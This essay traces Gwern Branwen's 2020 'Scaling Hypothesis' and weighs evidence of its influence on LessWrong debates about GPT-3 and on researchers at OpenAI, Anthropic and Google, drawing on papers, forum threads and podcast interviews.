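# Gwern Branwen's influence on belief in AI scaling at LessWrong and the frontier labs

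## The essay and the people who believed in scaling before it

Gwern Branwen, usually called Gwern, is the pseudonym of a writer and independent researcher who publishes long essays on his website, gwern.net. He learned to write by editing Wikipedia in the 2000s, and his interests range from catnip to Japanese animation, but people in artificial intelligence know him mainly for *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he wrote in 2020 and has added to since. In it, he argues that neural networks become generally intelligent mainly by growing, which requires more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more training data and more compute (the total amount of calculation).

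Admirers credit Branwen with influencing AI developers as well as writing a good essay. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, a conversation from August 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced Branwen by saying that he had "deeply influenced the people building AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and was among the first to foresee the growth of language models. Critics think his influence is exaggerated. Judging either view requires knowing what the essay argued and who had already argued it.

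### The argument

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, prompted the essay. It is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as the 1.5 billion of its predecessor, GPT-2, but its design was otherwise much the same. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described their method as a fairly straightforward enlargement of the earlier one.

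Branwen had expected the scale-up to disappoint. Several models of intermediate size had made him suspect that returns were already diminishing and that going beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. He changed his mind because the results matched a forecast.

The forecast was four months older than GPT-3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured each one's loss, the average penalty a model incurs for giving too little probability to the token that actually comes next. Where neither data nor compute held a model back, the loss followed a simple formula:

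L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant fitted to the measurements. A formula of this kind is called a scaling law. Because the exponent is small, the loss falls slowly as parameters are added. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, which is a cut of 5%. Using 10 times as many parameters cuts the loss by 16%, and using 117 times as many cuts it by 30%. For this reason, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the law as one of diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and compute. The network's shape had only a slight effect, even when the ratio of width to depth varied fortyfold.

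Branwen was struck by how well the trend held up. When Brown and colleagues plotted the loss of GPT-3 and its smaller versions against compute, the curve continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations.

His arithmetic here contains a slip. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats, a unit about 1.44 times as large. With both in nats, the loss falls from 2.3 to 1.73, or by roughly 25%. He went on to calculate that a thousand times more compute would bring the loss down to about 1.24, a further cut of 28%, and asked what new abilities that might bring. The correction helps his argument, because it makes this next step slightly larger than the last one, whereas his figures had made it look a good deal smaller.

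A weaker spot in the extrapolation is that, as Kaplan and colleagues had noticed, their laws for data and for compute contradict each other if extended far enough. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day) and a loss near 1.7 nats, and warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so a thousandfold increase would take about 360 times the compute at which they expected the laws to fail. Branwen did make his figure conditional on the curve continuing that far.

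Branwen found GPT-3's few-shot learning decisive. The model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. This ability depended heavily on size, as results on LAMBADA, a benchmark for predicting the last word of a passage, showed. When Brown and colleagues recast the task as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, with solved examples in front, the new format lowered the smallest model's performance by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%. GPT-3 had no component built for learning from examples. Branwen classed the ability as meta-learning, or learning to learn, and concluded that abilities which researchers thought would need special architectures appear by themselves once the model and its data are large enough.

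Branwen overstated the surprise when he called the meta-learning "unpredicted". Brown and colleagues had reasoned that learning from a prompt draws on many skills stored in the parameters, so it might improve with scale as the loss did, and they trained GPT-3 to test that idea. Kaplan and colleagues had also warned in January that a smooth fall in loss might hide qualitative changes in what models can do. Branwen's complaint does stand on one point, since no one, as far as he knew, had forecast which abilities would arrive at which size.

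The rest of the argument is extrapolation. If size alone had produced these gains, larger models should gain further abilities, and money was no real obstacle. Branwen estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million and that models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million, which is little compared with what governments spend on big science.

### Why size should help

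The mechanism Branwen suggested is more speculative. He pictured a large network as an ensemble of a vast number of small sub-models, each a partial solution to the prediction problem. Sub-models that merely fit quirks of the data would average out, leaving a preference for simple solutions.

A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of adding would take up, so early in training, or on little data, it memorises them. A large scrape of the internet contains far too many sums to store, and the simplest sub-model that still predicts well is one that actually adds. Branwen thought that the same pressure, applied across a great variety of tasks, would eventually favour sub-models that are good at working out what a new task is. GPT-2 was apparently too small, or too briefly trained, for those sub-models to become dominant.

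Branwen explains why predicting text should require anything like understanding by looking at the errors that remain as a model improves. In his illustrative numbers, learning only how often letters and spaces occur lowers a model's error from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning vocabulary and spelling lowers it to 3 or 4, and near 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the remaining mistakes are rare and add almost nothing to the average error. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", for example, lowers it by less than 0.02 bits per character. People achieve about 0.7 bits. Since a good model has already learned the easy regularities, Branwen argues, what it still lacks must include reasoning, physical common sense and a grasp of what other people know.

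He wrote that this argument had never persuaded him because it "feels too much like a magic trick". A low enough loss might well require understanding, but the argument doesn't show that a real network would reach that loss with a realistic amount of text. It might have needed more text than exists, or spent all its capacity on surface facts. GPT-3 persuaded him, but the theory remains unsettled. Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 research and now runs the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that nobody yet had a satisfying explanation of why scaling works.

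### The strong and the weak hypothesis

The strong scaling hypothesis holds that, given an architecture that scales, researchers can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Branwen ascribed a weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. On that view, general AI needs the right algorithms, which researchers must find much as if they were copying the brain one module at a time. Compute matters because it helps them find and then run these algorithms.

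A laboratory that holds the weak view spends its money refining components and, by Branwen's guess, needs another decade or two, while one that holds the strong view trains the biggest model it can afford to find out what it does. Branwen thought OpenAI had bet on the strong view, and that richer rivals had the hardware and the people to copy it but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He was judging DeepMind from the outside, and conceded in a footnote that he was unsure his reading fitted Shane Legg, one of its founders.

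### The earlier believers

Branwen called scaling an old paradigm and named some people who had believed in it while most of the field thought them deluded: Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever, Legg and Amodei. The surviving texts and recollections mostly support his account, although these people did not all believe quite the same thing.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the roboticist Hans Moravec traced his view that AI needed more computing power to the early 1970s, when he found that a mainframe could not handle even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in 1978, Moravec estimated that computers were too weak by a factor of a million and thought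 the gap could be closed in ten years.

That was much too early, and by 1998 he had moved the date. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and expected cheap computers to match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates that power from the retina. Computer vision programs that do the retina's work need about 1,000 million instructions per second, and the brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching the brain would take about 100 trillion instructions per second. In the published exchange of Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether one could then speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Two decades later, OpenAI tried something similar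 by giving a few researchers supercomputers.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the same kind of extrapolation to a mass readership, notably with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Legg attached probabilities to it in his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, giving 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI, 2028 as the mean, and a 90% probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The blogger Al Fin reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (December 2009) that Legg started from hardware, expecting machines capable of 10^18 operations per second to be common by 2020.

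All of these forecasts derive a date from hardware by comparing it with the brain. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, provided broad evidence of a different kind by measuring how error changes with scale. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used roughly fifty years of processor time to train networks on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power of the amount of training data, with exponents between about −0.07 and −0.35. Better architectures shifted the curve down without making it steeper, which is a difficulty for the view that progress comes from clever ideas. They also cited an earlier power law in speech recognition, from a 2016 paper whose first author was Amodei.

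Amodei had worked at Baidu before joining OpenAI. He told Patel in 2023 that his view formed between 2014 and 2017, starting with speech recognition, where he added layers and data, trained for longer and kept seeing the same patterns. He thought they were peculiar to speech until shortly before OpenAI began, when he met Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn". In *Dario Amodei*, from February 2026, he described to Patel a 2017 document he had called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he said that clever new methods mattered little and listed about seven things that did matter, including raw compute, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training and an objective that can keep scaling.

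Amodei gave this account long after the event, and he has some interest in being seen as early. The date is also uncertain, because he recalled that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in 2018. Either year is well before Branwen's essay. He told Patel that when he saw language models scale in 2019, he put the chance that it would all work at about 50%.

Amodei regards "The Bitter Lesson", which the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton published in 2019, as basically the same hypothesis. But Sutton himself is unpersuaded by large language models, according to Patel, who has interviewed him. A person can believe that compute matters more than ingenuity in the long run and still think that predicting internet text is the wrong way to use it.

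### How Branwen came round

Branwen was sceptical at first. He told Patel in 2024 that when he read Moravec and Kurzweil in the mid-2000s, he found it ludicrous to think that a large enough computer would bring the right algorithm into existence. He thought algorithms were hard and needed deep insight. Amodei read Kurzweil at about the same time and also thought that what he described looked far away.

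AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won over much of the field in 2012, unsettled both Amodei and Branwen. Amodei began running experiments, while Branwen kept reading papers and following Legg's blog. Year after year, Branwen saw that datasets, models and the number of processors were growing, and that networks were proving useful for more things. He remembers no single moment of conversion. GPT-2 shook him, and he calls GPT-3 "the crucial test" because if scaling was bogus, such a large jump in size should have produced an unimpressive paper. When he reached the chart of few-shot learning, on the first page or two, he decided that Legg, Moravec and Kurzweil had been right. Then he looked at Twitter, where people were complaining that the model did not even beat the best existing systems, and got angry enough to write the essay.

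So he came to believe in scaling before most commentators did, but after the people he was writing about. His 2024 account is a recollection, but the essay supports it, since he also admits there to years of scepticism and to having expected the curves to bend.

### What "influence" can mean

Branwen wrote his essay in response to GPT-3, so it cannot have caused OpenAI to build the model. Brown and colleagues credit Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with having "initially predicted" that a giant language model would keep improving, and describe Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling such models. In this case OpenAI influenced Branwen, who took his main charts from the company's two papers.

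The same goes for the founding of Anthropic. Five of the seven founders listed by InterCapital, an investment firm, had co-written the GPT-3 paper: Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jack Clark. All of them except Clark had also co-written the scaling-laws paper. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the group at OpenAI who recognised the scaling laws in 2019 and 2020 left at the end of 2020 and became his co-founders. These people could learn very little about scaling from Branwen's essay, since it was largely about their own work.

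That leaves the people who had not made up their minds about scaling by the middle of 2020. They included people at other laboratories, investors, students, and users of LessWrong, a forum where self-described rationalists discuss reasoning and the risks of AI. For this group, "influence" can mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

- He said it first. This is a claim of priority, and dated documents decide it. For the general idea it is false by decades, and for measured scaling laws by at least two and a half years. Patel's narrower version, that Branwen was one of the few people outside OpenAI with a detailed picture in 2020, may well be true.
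- People read it. Links, comments and citations can establish this much. They cannot show that a reader agreed, and a researcher may cite an essay for a view that he or she had held for years.
- It changed what they believed. The best evidence is acknowledged influence, a person's own statement that the text changed his or her mind. Such a statement is worth more if it dates from near the time, and if the person is on record as having thought otherwise before.
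- It changed what they did. This is counterfactual influence, the difference between what people did and what they would have done had Branwen never written the essay. It is the hardest of the four to show, because anyone who read him in 2020 could also read the two OpenAI papers, and from that July a limited public could try GPT-3 for themselves.

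## How LessWrong took up the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, after years of warning about superintelligent machines. Members vote on each other's posts and comments, and the site displays the total as a score called karma. Moderators choose a few posts to send to a wider list of readers. Posts and comments are dated, so one can check what people thought about scaling before they could have read Branwen's essay and what they wrote afterwards.

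### Before GPT-3

The forum's members worried about AI but didn't agree on what kind to expect. In 2016 the safety researcher Paul Christiano urged colleagues to prepare for "prosaic" AGI, built with existing techniques and no new insight into intelligence, but many worked on other things. In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, complained in the comments on his post *Are we in an AI overhang?* that a lot of safety work looked suited to "a hypothetical kind of AI" and not to the systems people were building. Another member wondered whether a tiny organisation founded around 2010 to work on making scaled-up versions of the systems of the time safe would have achieved more than Yudkowsky's own Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The member was unsure, because such a group might have attracted money and talent early or become a laughing stock by 2015.

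Some of Branwen's readers, though, already half believed that scale might be enough when he made the case for it. One member wrote down predictions about GPT-3 on 21 March 2019, five weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2. Another, who summarised the GPT-3 paper when it came out, had long heard people quietly suggest that ordinary training on sufficiently varied tasks could produce general reasoning.

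### The quarrel over GPT-3's results

LessWrong users were arguing about the GPT-3 paper within days. In late May 2020 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who had used GPT-2 heavily and built a chatbot on it, called the new model "just a bigger GPT-2" in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. He thought GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed what enlarging a language model could do, but that everyone knew this by the time GPT-3 appeared, since other groups had already trained models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters.

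He was no more impressed by the few-shot learning. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, GPT-3 did better with one worked example than with none, but further examples added little. He also thought the arithmetic tests could not show what the researchers wanted. If the model had learned real arithmetic from its training text, it should hardly need 50 solved sums to recognise another one, and its success would be little evidence that it learns from examples. Alternatively, it might have a general ability to infer the rules of any formal system from examples. That would be remarkable, but testing it would require made-up arithmetics in which the plus sign means something else, and the paper had no such test.

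Branwen mocked the criticism. He compared nostalgebraist to "Reviewer #3", the proverbially unreasonable referee, and said he was only complaining that the paper varied the number of examples too little and neglected the tasks he happened to like. Branwen had a point about the first complaint, because nostalgebraist admitted in a second instalment that he had overlooked a chart near the front of the paper. The chart showed larger models gaining more from extra examples, and was apparently the same one that had converted Branwen. After seeing it, nostalgebraist still thought it mattered mainly to people who care about benchmark scores.

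The sarcasm hid a real disagreement about what to extrapolate. The loss fell smoothly with model size, but nostalgebraist pointed to plots in the paper's appendix where performance on particular tasks did not improve smoothly. A member called dxu replied that scores on several tasks had jumped at the largest sizes, so a flat line might only mean that the jump was still to come. Branwen later explained the smooth curve as an average over hundreds or thousands of abilities, each of which arrives fairly abruptly. This is plausible and fits both observations, but anyone who accepts it can explain away a flat benchmark by saying that the model is not yet big enough.

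Both men also trusted their own experience of the models over benchmarks, but they reached opposite conclusions. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* Branwen urges readers to look at samples of GPT-3's writing, since the standard graphs give a poor feel for it. nostalgebraist had worked with all four released sizes of GPT-2 and seen the same patterns of ignorance persist from 117 million parameters to 1.5 billion. He was waiting for evidence that GPT-3 was more than his "old, goofy friend with another lovely makeover". A commenter soon offered some evidence for Branwen's side, reporting that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap between GPT-3 and specially trained models on a test of word meanings by rewording the prompt. This suggests that the paper's prompts had understated the model's ability.

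Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that disappointment had been "the consensus" when the GPT-3 paper appeared. That may be true of machine-learning researchers, but it describes LessWrong poorly. The highest-rated comment under nostalgebraist's post came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI. He argued that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that scaling up would bring more general abilities, and that OpenAI had now confirmed the prediction. The post drew so many downvotes that another member protested. Someone recommending reading on GPT-3 called nostalgebraist's position contrarian and pointed people to Branwen for the optimistic case. In a later review, nostalgebraist judged that most of his criticisms had held up, but said the hostile comments had made him doubt whether such posts were worth writing there.

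Kokotajlo drew his conclusion from OpenAI's two papers and did not need Branwen's essay to reach it. Much of the forum was already inclined to be impressed.

### Jones and the overhang

Two months later Jones asked what would happen if large companies drew the same conclusion. He used "overhang" to mean a period when people could already build transformative AI but had not realised it. He feared that GPT-3 would prompt companies such as Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times larger, "with timelines measured in months".

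His case rested on what such companies could afford. To the $5 million or so for GPT-3's compute he added perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were together spending very roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment, so a $1 billion model was within their means. Then he looked for obstacles:

- **Text.** The data a model needs grows with the square root of compute, so a thousandfold scale-up would require about 10 trillion tokens. Jones thought that the world's 130 million books alone held more words than that.
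- **Chips.** If several companies scaled up a hundredfold at once, they could exhaust Nvidia's supply, and new production would take longer than a few months.
- **Running costs.** GPT-3 could produce about 500 pages for a dollar. A model 1,000 times as expensive to run would cost $2 a page, which is still cheap next to a human writer.
- **The scaling law itself.** Jones guessed that training on longer passages might push back the point at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail, and said he might be misunderstanding something.

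In the post, Jones credits a member called orthonormal with prompting the idea and does not mention Branwen. In the comments, however, he told Branwen that two of his comments had "kicked me into thinking" about how long a successful person can defend a failing theory. He added that "AI anxiety" first appeared in his diary on 3 June, with a link to Branwen's May newsletter, where the argument about GPT-3 first appeared. This is unusually good evidence, because Jones gave it within two months and had a written record to consult. But 3 June was only six days after OpenAI released the paper, and nine months later Jones described his change of mind as a response to GPT-3. He encountered the newsletter and the model at about the same time, and may not be able to separate their effects himself.

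That later comment is also sobering about how far the alarm had spread. Jones now found his post "shrill", since nobody had publicised anything close to a hundredfold increase in compute, and people with large budgets had been harder to convince than he expected. He knew of no one else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even in circles he would have thought primed to do so. (He later joined Anthropic.)

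### Would anyone else have scaled?

Branwen's most consequential contribution to LessWrong may have been a comment under Jones's post. Someone had asked why Google, which invented the transformer (the design behind the GPT models), had not already trained such a model in secret. Branwen replied that Google's researchers did not believe in scaling as OpenAI's did. He said that DeepMind held the weak hypothesis, and that Google Brain, the company's other AI group, was too practical to spend heavily on such a speculative idea. He said he would watch whether organisations beyond "the usual suspects" joined in.

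Within a month, other members were using this as a premise. In August 2020 they discussed whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. One defender of OpenAI argued that spending heavily on compute early would make later progress smoother and less surprising, and that bigger models were coming anyway. A critic cited Branwen's comment in reply, arguing that if nobody else with the resources was interested, very large models would probably have been years away without OpenAI, and OpenAI was bringing the danger closer. The critic added that anyone who disagreed should be able to show where Branwen had gone wrong.

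This relied heavily on one outsider's reading of how rival laboratories thought, and the defender sensibly objected that a company can build large models without believing that they lead to AGI. Nvidia had trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built its 17-billion-parameter one mainly to test some software. Competition would push such firms to build larger models one paper at a time, and they would trail OpenAI by "at best a handful of years".

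Branwen joined in to argue that a handful of years was exactly what mattered. He thought a group would try scaling only when its resources multiplied by its fanaticism exceeded some threshold. Many organisations, he said, could have trained a network like AlexNet years or even decades earlier, but no one was fanatical enough until the hardware cost about $1,000. And if AGI might arrive within a decade or so, a few years could decide who built it. He also pointed out that in the 86 days since the GPT-3 paper, no one had announced a comparable model even as large as Microsoft's.

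AlexNet is his best argument because it shows that firms can ignore a profitable method for a long time. The defender fairly answered that fanaticism is scarce when there are no results to show, and that by 2020 there were plenty of results. The 86 days prove little, because a laboratory that began planning on the day the paper appeared could hardly have trained and announced a giant model by late August. Branwen himself later said that DeepMind had come round fairly quickly.

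By the end the two largely agreed on the facts, since both accepted that OpenAI was a few years ahead. The defender thought that getting AGI in 2024 instead of 2026 would make little difference to safety research and that OpenAI was probably a better owner than whoever came next. Branwen had changed the starting point of the discussion, because members now argued about OpenAI's responsibility using his account of its competitors.

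### The danger of being persuasive

If Branwen was right that rivals lacked only conviction, persuading them was dangerous. People on the forum had worried about something similar since at least 2017, when *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that warnings about superintelligence had helped inspire an organisation that might hasten it. Under Jones's post, a member objected to plans to share Branwen's comment more widely, calling it "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete" with OpenAI. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen had already shared it on Twitter.

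Jones thought the objection overrated the comment's influence, because OpenAI was showing GPT-3 to the public and Google executives did not need a forum to make them ask why a competitor had something they lacked. The moderator who selected the post had also wondered whether it was an infohazard, true information that does harm by spreading. He went ahead because he believed that many machine-learning researchers already held the view, that the post had readers elsewhere, and that those most concerned about safety would benefit from an open discussion.

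*Just Pivot to AI*, a post written after the release of ChatGPT, takes a much harder line. It calls the scaling hypothesis a "Thielian secret", after the investor Peter Thiel's term for an important truth that few people accept. The author thought that while it remained a secret, doing anything that might convince more people of it was "extremely risky, and imo very unethical", even if OpenAI seemed likely to give it away. The author had therefore told people not to work on AI at all, partly because any impressive project might convince others. After ChatGPT, with an arms race under way, the author dropped that advice and thought it worth working on AI projects to steer the technology, though still not on raising capabilities at the top laboratories.

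The post does not name Branwen, but few people fit the charge better. He had described scaling as a secret that OpenAI was betting on, and he kept explaining it in public. However, the post also contains evidence against his influence. According to its author, Facebook's researchers were not convinced until ChatGPT, two and a half years after Branwen's essay. Critics can still blame Branwen for taking the risk, but to blame him for the race they would have to find a decision-maker whom he persuaded and GPT-3 did not.

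### What the scores measure

In October 2020 Branwen announced r/MLScaling, a Reddit forum for scaling research. A year later he posted a bibliography of the field, irritated that people were debating the limits of deep learning without knowing the research on scaling laws. He also answered questions in comment threads, where one member returned after two years to ask whether he now considered Google's and Facebook's laboratories "scale-pilled".

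The announcements received little karma. On LessWrong's *Scaling Laws* page, the post announcing the subreddit has 21 points and no comments, and the one announcing the bibliography has 35 points and nine comments, some of them about a missing link. The highest-scoring post on the page is nostalgebraist's 2022 post on DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with 425 points and 129 comments. This gap doesn't show that the sceptic had more influence, because nostalgebraist's post was a full essay, while Branwen's two were brief pointers to other websites, which people can use for years without returning to vote.

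Votes are an even worse guide to belief. One member upvoted *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* while disagreeing with much of it, because they thought the forum needed that kind of criticism. People may also have subscribed to Branwen's newsletter for reasons other than scaling. It had outgrown a 5,000-subscriber limit by the time of *May 2020 News*, but that issue also covered anime image generators and included a book review. When he posted it to LessWrong as *May Gwern.net newsletter w GPT-3 commentary*, readers discussed his website's dark mode in the comments.

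Edouard Harris's *AI takeoff story* (2021) adopts the scaling hypothesis as a premise, which is not the same as believing it. In the story, the hypothesis is "completely right", simple designs beat clever ones, and the groups that accept this first gain an early lead. The story shows that by then a writer could expect LessWrong readers to follow such a plot. Harris thanks three people for suggesting the story or commenting on it, and Branwen is not among them.

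### Members in their own words

A few people did say what had changed their minds. In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, one member's confidence that language models could be scaled up rose from about 60% to 90%, and their estimate of the chance of being within five years of transformative AI rose from 20% to 30%. Another went from less than 30% to more than 60% on whether current techniques would lead to superintelligence. Neither mentioned Branwen. The second credited his own failed attempts to make GPT-2 do arithmetic and GPT-3's sudden gains on certain tasks, which dxu had pointed out.

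Those who did name Branwen mostly reported a smaller influence. The moderator who selected Jones's post said that Branwen's comment on the laboratories had improved his picture of the field, but warned against treating it as a complete account. Branwen's "glowing review" of GPT-3 led one reader, who had not seen the paper, to expect that the model had beaten the best existing systems on SuperGLUE. The reader learned from nostalgebraist that it had not.

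The clearest statement about timelines comes from a Reddit discussion of Branwen's collection of GPT-3's creative writing. A graduate student who studied AI and language said that reading the page had brought forward their estimate for human-level AI by about 30 years. Branwen chose the samples and wrote the commentary, but GPT-3 wrote much of what the student read.

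## Citations and testimony from AI researchers

Patel claimed that Branwen "deeply influenced the people building AGI", a group that includes few of those who argued about GPT-3 on LessWrong. If Patel is right, some staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind should have cited Branwen or described his effect on them.

Patel did not name any of them. He made the claim while introducing his interview with Branwen, published as *Gwern* on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and then immediately asked about the benefits of anonymity. In more than an hour and a half of conversation, neither man mentions a researcher whom Branwen had persuaded. Hosts tend to praise their guests, and Patel also wanted to help Branwen, whom he later talked into setting up a donation page.

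Branwen claims less influence for himself. He wrote that he agreed to the interview partly to get "my small part of the story on the record". He named Legg and Amodei as others who had been right, and did not suggest that either had learned from him.

When Patel asked Branwen about getting one's writing into the text that language models learn from, Branwen argued that writing is one of the few ways an outsider can still affect future models. He said that unless you hold one of a handful of key roles or work at a frontier laboratory, your influence "rounds off to 0". He reports that Claude 3, an Anthropic model, sometimes includes a character named Gwern in its output, as a mentor or old wizard. This suggests that the model was trained on a good deal of text by or about him, but not that its engineers read any of it.

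### What reference lists leave out

There is no good count of how often papers from the three laboratories cite gwern.net. Only citations of the scaling argument bear on Patel's claim, and a raw count would also include citations of Branwen's other work. Branwen published poems and stories by GPT-3, gave advice on prompting, and helped assemble a large set of tagged anime pictures for training image models.

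Even those would miss people like Andy Jones, who told Branwen in 2020 that his comments had set him thinking. In April 2021, Jones published *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. The largest experiments in machine learning had become too expensive for all but a few institutions, though researchers could often predict their results from a series of smaller ones. Jones asked whether such predictions also work when the problem grows as well as the model. He trained AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing method, on Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The performance he could get from a fixed amount of compute fell predictably as the board grew, so researchers could use cheap experiments on small boards to predict the results of expensive ones on large boards.

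Branwen does not appear in the paper's 51 references or its acknowledgements, where Jones thanks Kaplan, Christiano and the safety researcher Jan Leike, among others.

Jones did not need to cite Branwen in his paper on Hex, because a paper has to cite the measurements it builds on and Branwen had not measured anything. Papers also have no customary place for authors to record what made them choose their subject. Jones acknowledged Branwen's influence on a forum, but nothing in the paper shows that he had read Branwen. In a note added to his copy of the interview, Branwen refers readers to "Jones 2021", apparently this paper.

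One paper can't show how common such omissions are, but there are reasons to expect more of them. Much of Branwen's contribution was pointing to other people's work, as with the subreddit and bibliography he announced on LessWrong. He told Patel that the 2017 Baidu paper on scaling should have been the most important of its year, but that people neglected it because it had no immediate use and they were busy discussing transformers and AlphaZero. Anyone who finds that paper through his bibliography and builds on it will rightly cite Hestness and colleagues rather than Branwen. The essay is also awkward to cite. Branwen dates it to 28 May 2020, the day the GPT-3 paper came out, but he has kept adding to it, so two people who cite it may have read rather different texts.

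Branwen told Patel that the research literature systematically falsifies the origins of ideas, because authors tell a pleasant story of insight and leave out the trial and error, the computing power and the luck. He wasn't talking about uncredited bloggers, though the same habit would hide their influence too. Because researchers sometimes fail to credit an essay that influenced them, a missing citation is weak evidence that it had no influence, but this gives no reason to assume that it did.

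### Sholto Douglas's account

The best testimony comes from another of Patel's 2024 interviews, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Douglas was then working on Google's Gemini models, and Bricken was at Anthropic, studying what happens inside language models. Patel asked Douglas how Google came to notice and hire him.

Douglas had studied robotics but failed to get into the graduate programmes he wanted. He worked at the consultancy McKinsey and did his own research at night and at weekends. At first much of this work was specific to robots. Then he read *The Scaling Hypothesis*, "got completely scaling-pilled", and decided that the way to solve robotics was to scale up large multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text.

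Douglas got a grant of computing time from Google's Tensor Research Cloud and began asking online how to use it well. James Bradbury, then at Google, had thought he knew everyone in the world who was asking such questions. He looked at the robotics work on Douglas's blog and got in touch. As Douglas later understood it, Google hired him as an experiment in pairing a very keen newcomer with some of its best engineers.

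Douglas acknowledged the essay's influence on him, and his testimony is better evidence than most. He brought up the essay himself, in answer to a question unrelated to Branwen. He could also say what he was working on before he read it and what he did next, so the essay changed his work as well as his opinion. That change had consequences. Patel opened the episode by quoting the AI researcher Noam Brown, who said that Douglas had been in the field for only a year and a half and that insiders already knew him as one of the most important people behind Gemini's success.

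Douglas would very probably have come across OpenAI's papers without Branwen's essay. He already believed that AI was one of the best ways to improve the future, and had gone to McKinsey to learn what people do at work so that he could automate it. He was also reading papers obsessively every night, and noticing the same patterns in language, vision and robotics. The essay may have saved him some months, or turned him towards large models before he had invested more in robots. He doesn't claim a larger effect, and says only that it was "in part" why his work changed.

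If Brown's figure of a year and a half is about right, Douglas joined Google in the second half of 2022. GPT-3 was two years old by then, and Google was already training larger models. Douglas could therefore help carry out Google's existing plan, but he did not bring the idea of scaling to the company.

The essay could still have affected how useful that recruit was. Douglas thinks thousands of Google's engineers, perhaps tens of thousands, are about as good at software as he is, and that many would beat him on a well-defined task. He attributes his success partly to choosing problems where progress would make a big difference, and a persuasive essay about what matters in AI could help with that choice. But he also credits the persistence he learned at McKinsey and the engineers who taught him in his first months at Google.

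Elsewhere in the conversation, Douglas says that the key step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was the sudden appearance of meta-learning. Branwen interpreted the results the same way. Douglas may have been influenced by the essay here, but he could also have picked up the term "meta-learning" from the GPT-3 paper, where Brown and colleagues use it.

Bricken's account of how he joined Anthropic doesn't mention Branwen. He moved into computational neuroscience and wrote a paper relating the cerebellum to attention, the operation that determines which earlier tokens a transformer uses. He then worked on sparse networks, in which few neurons are active at once. This overlapped with research at Anthropic, and he sent drafts to Tristan Hume, who worked there. Hume liked them, and Bricken became his resident and then a permanent employee. Patel, however, brought up Branwen when they discussed the brain, citing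 Branwen's point that humans have more neurons in particular regions. Bricken replied by describing a memory algorithm from the 1980s.

Interviews of this sort are likely to make an essay look more influential than it was. Patel called both guests good friends, and Douglas was talking to a host who admired Branwen. People asked about their careers also tend to look for turning points, and a single essay fits that role better than two years of reading. A more serious problem is that Patel interviews people who succeeded. Someone who read the same essay, worked the same hours and never heard from Google would not have been on the programme, so listeners can't tell what proportion of Branwen's readers became successful researchers.

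### Dario Amodei's acknowledgement

Dario Amodei is the most senior person at a laboratory to have mentioned Branwen in connection with scaling. In late 2024, Lex Fridman asked him on his podcast about the history of the scaling hypothesis (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Amodei said that Sutskever might have been the first to hold such a view and that a few others reached similar views around the same time, giving Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" and Branwen's essay as examples.

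"Around the same time" is imprecise, because by his own account Amodei was convinced years before Gwern's essay came out. His answer shows that the head of Anthropic knows the essay and groups it with Sutton's, but the essay cannot have persuaded him.

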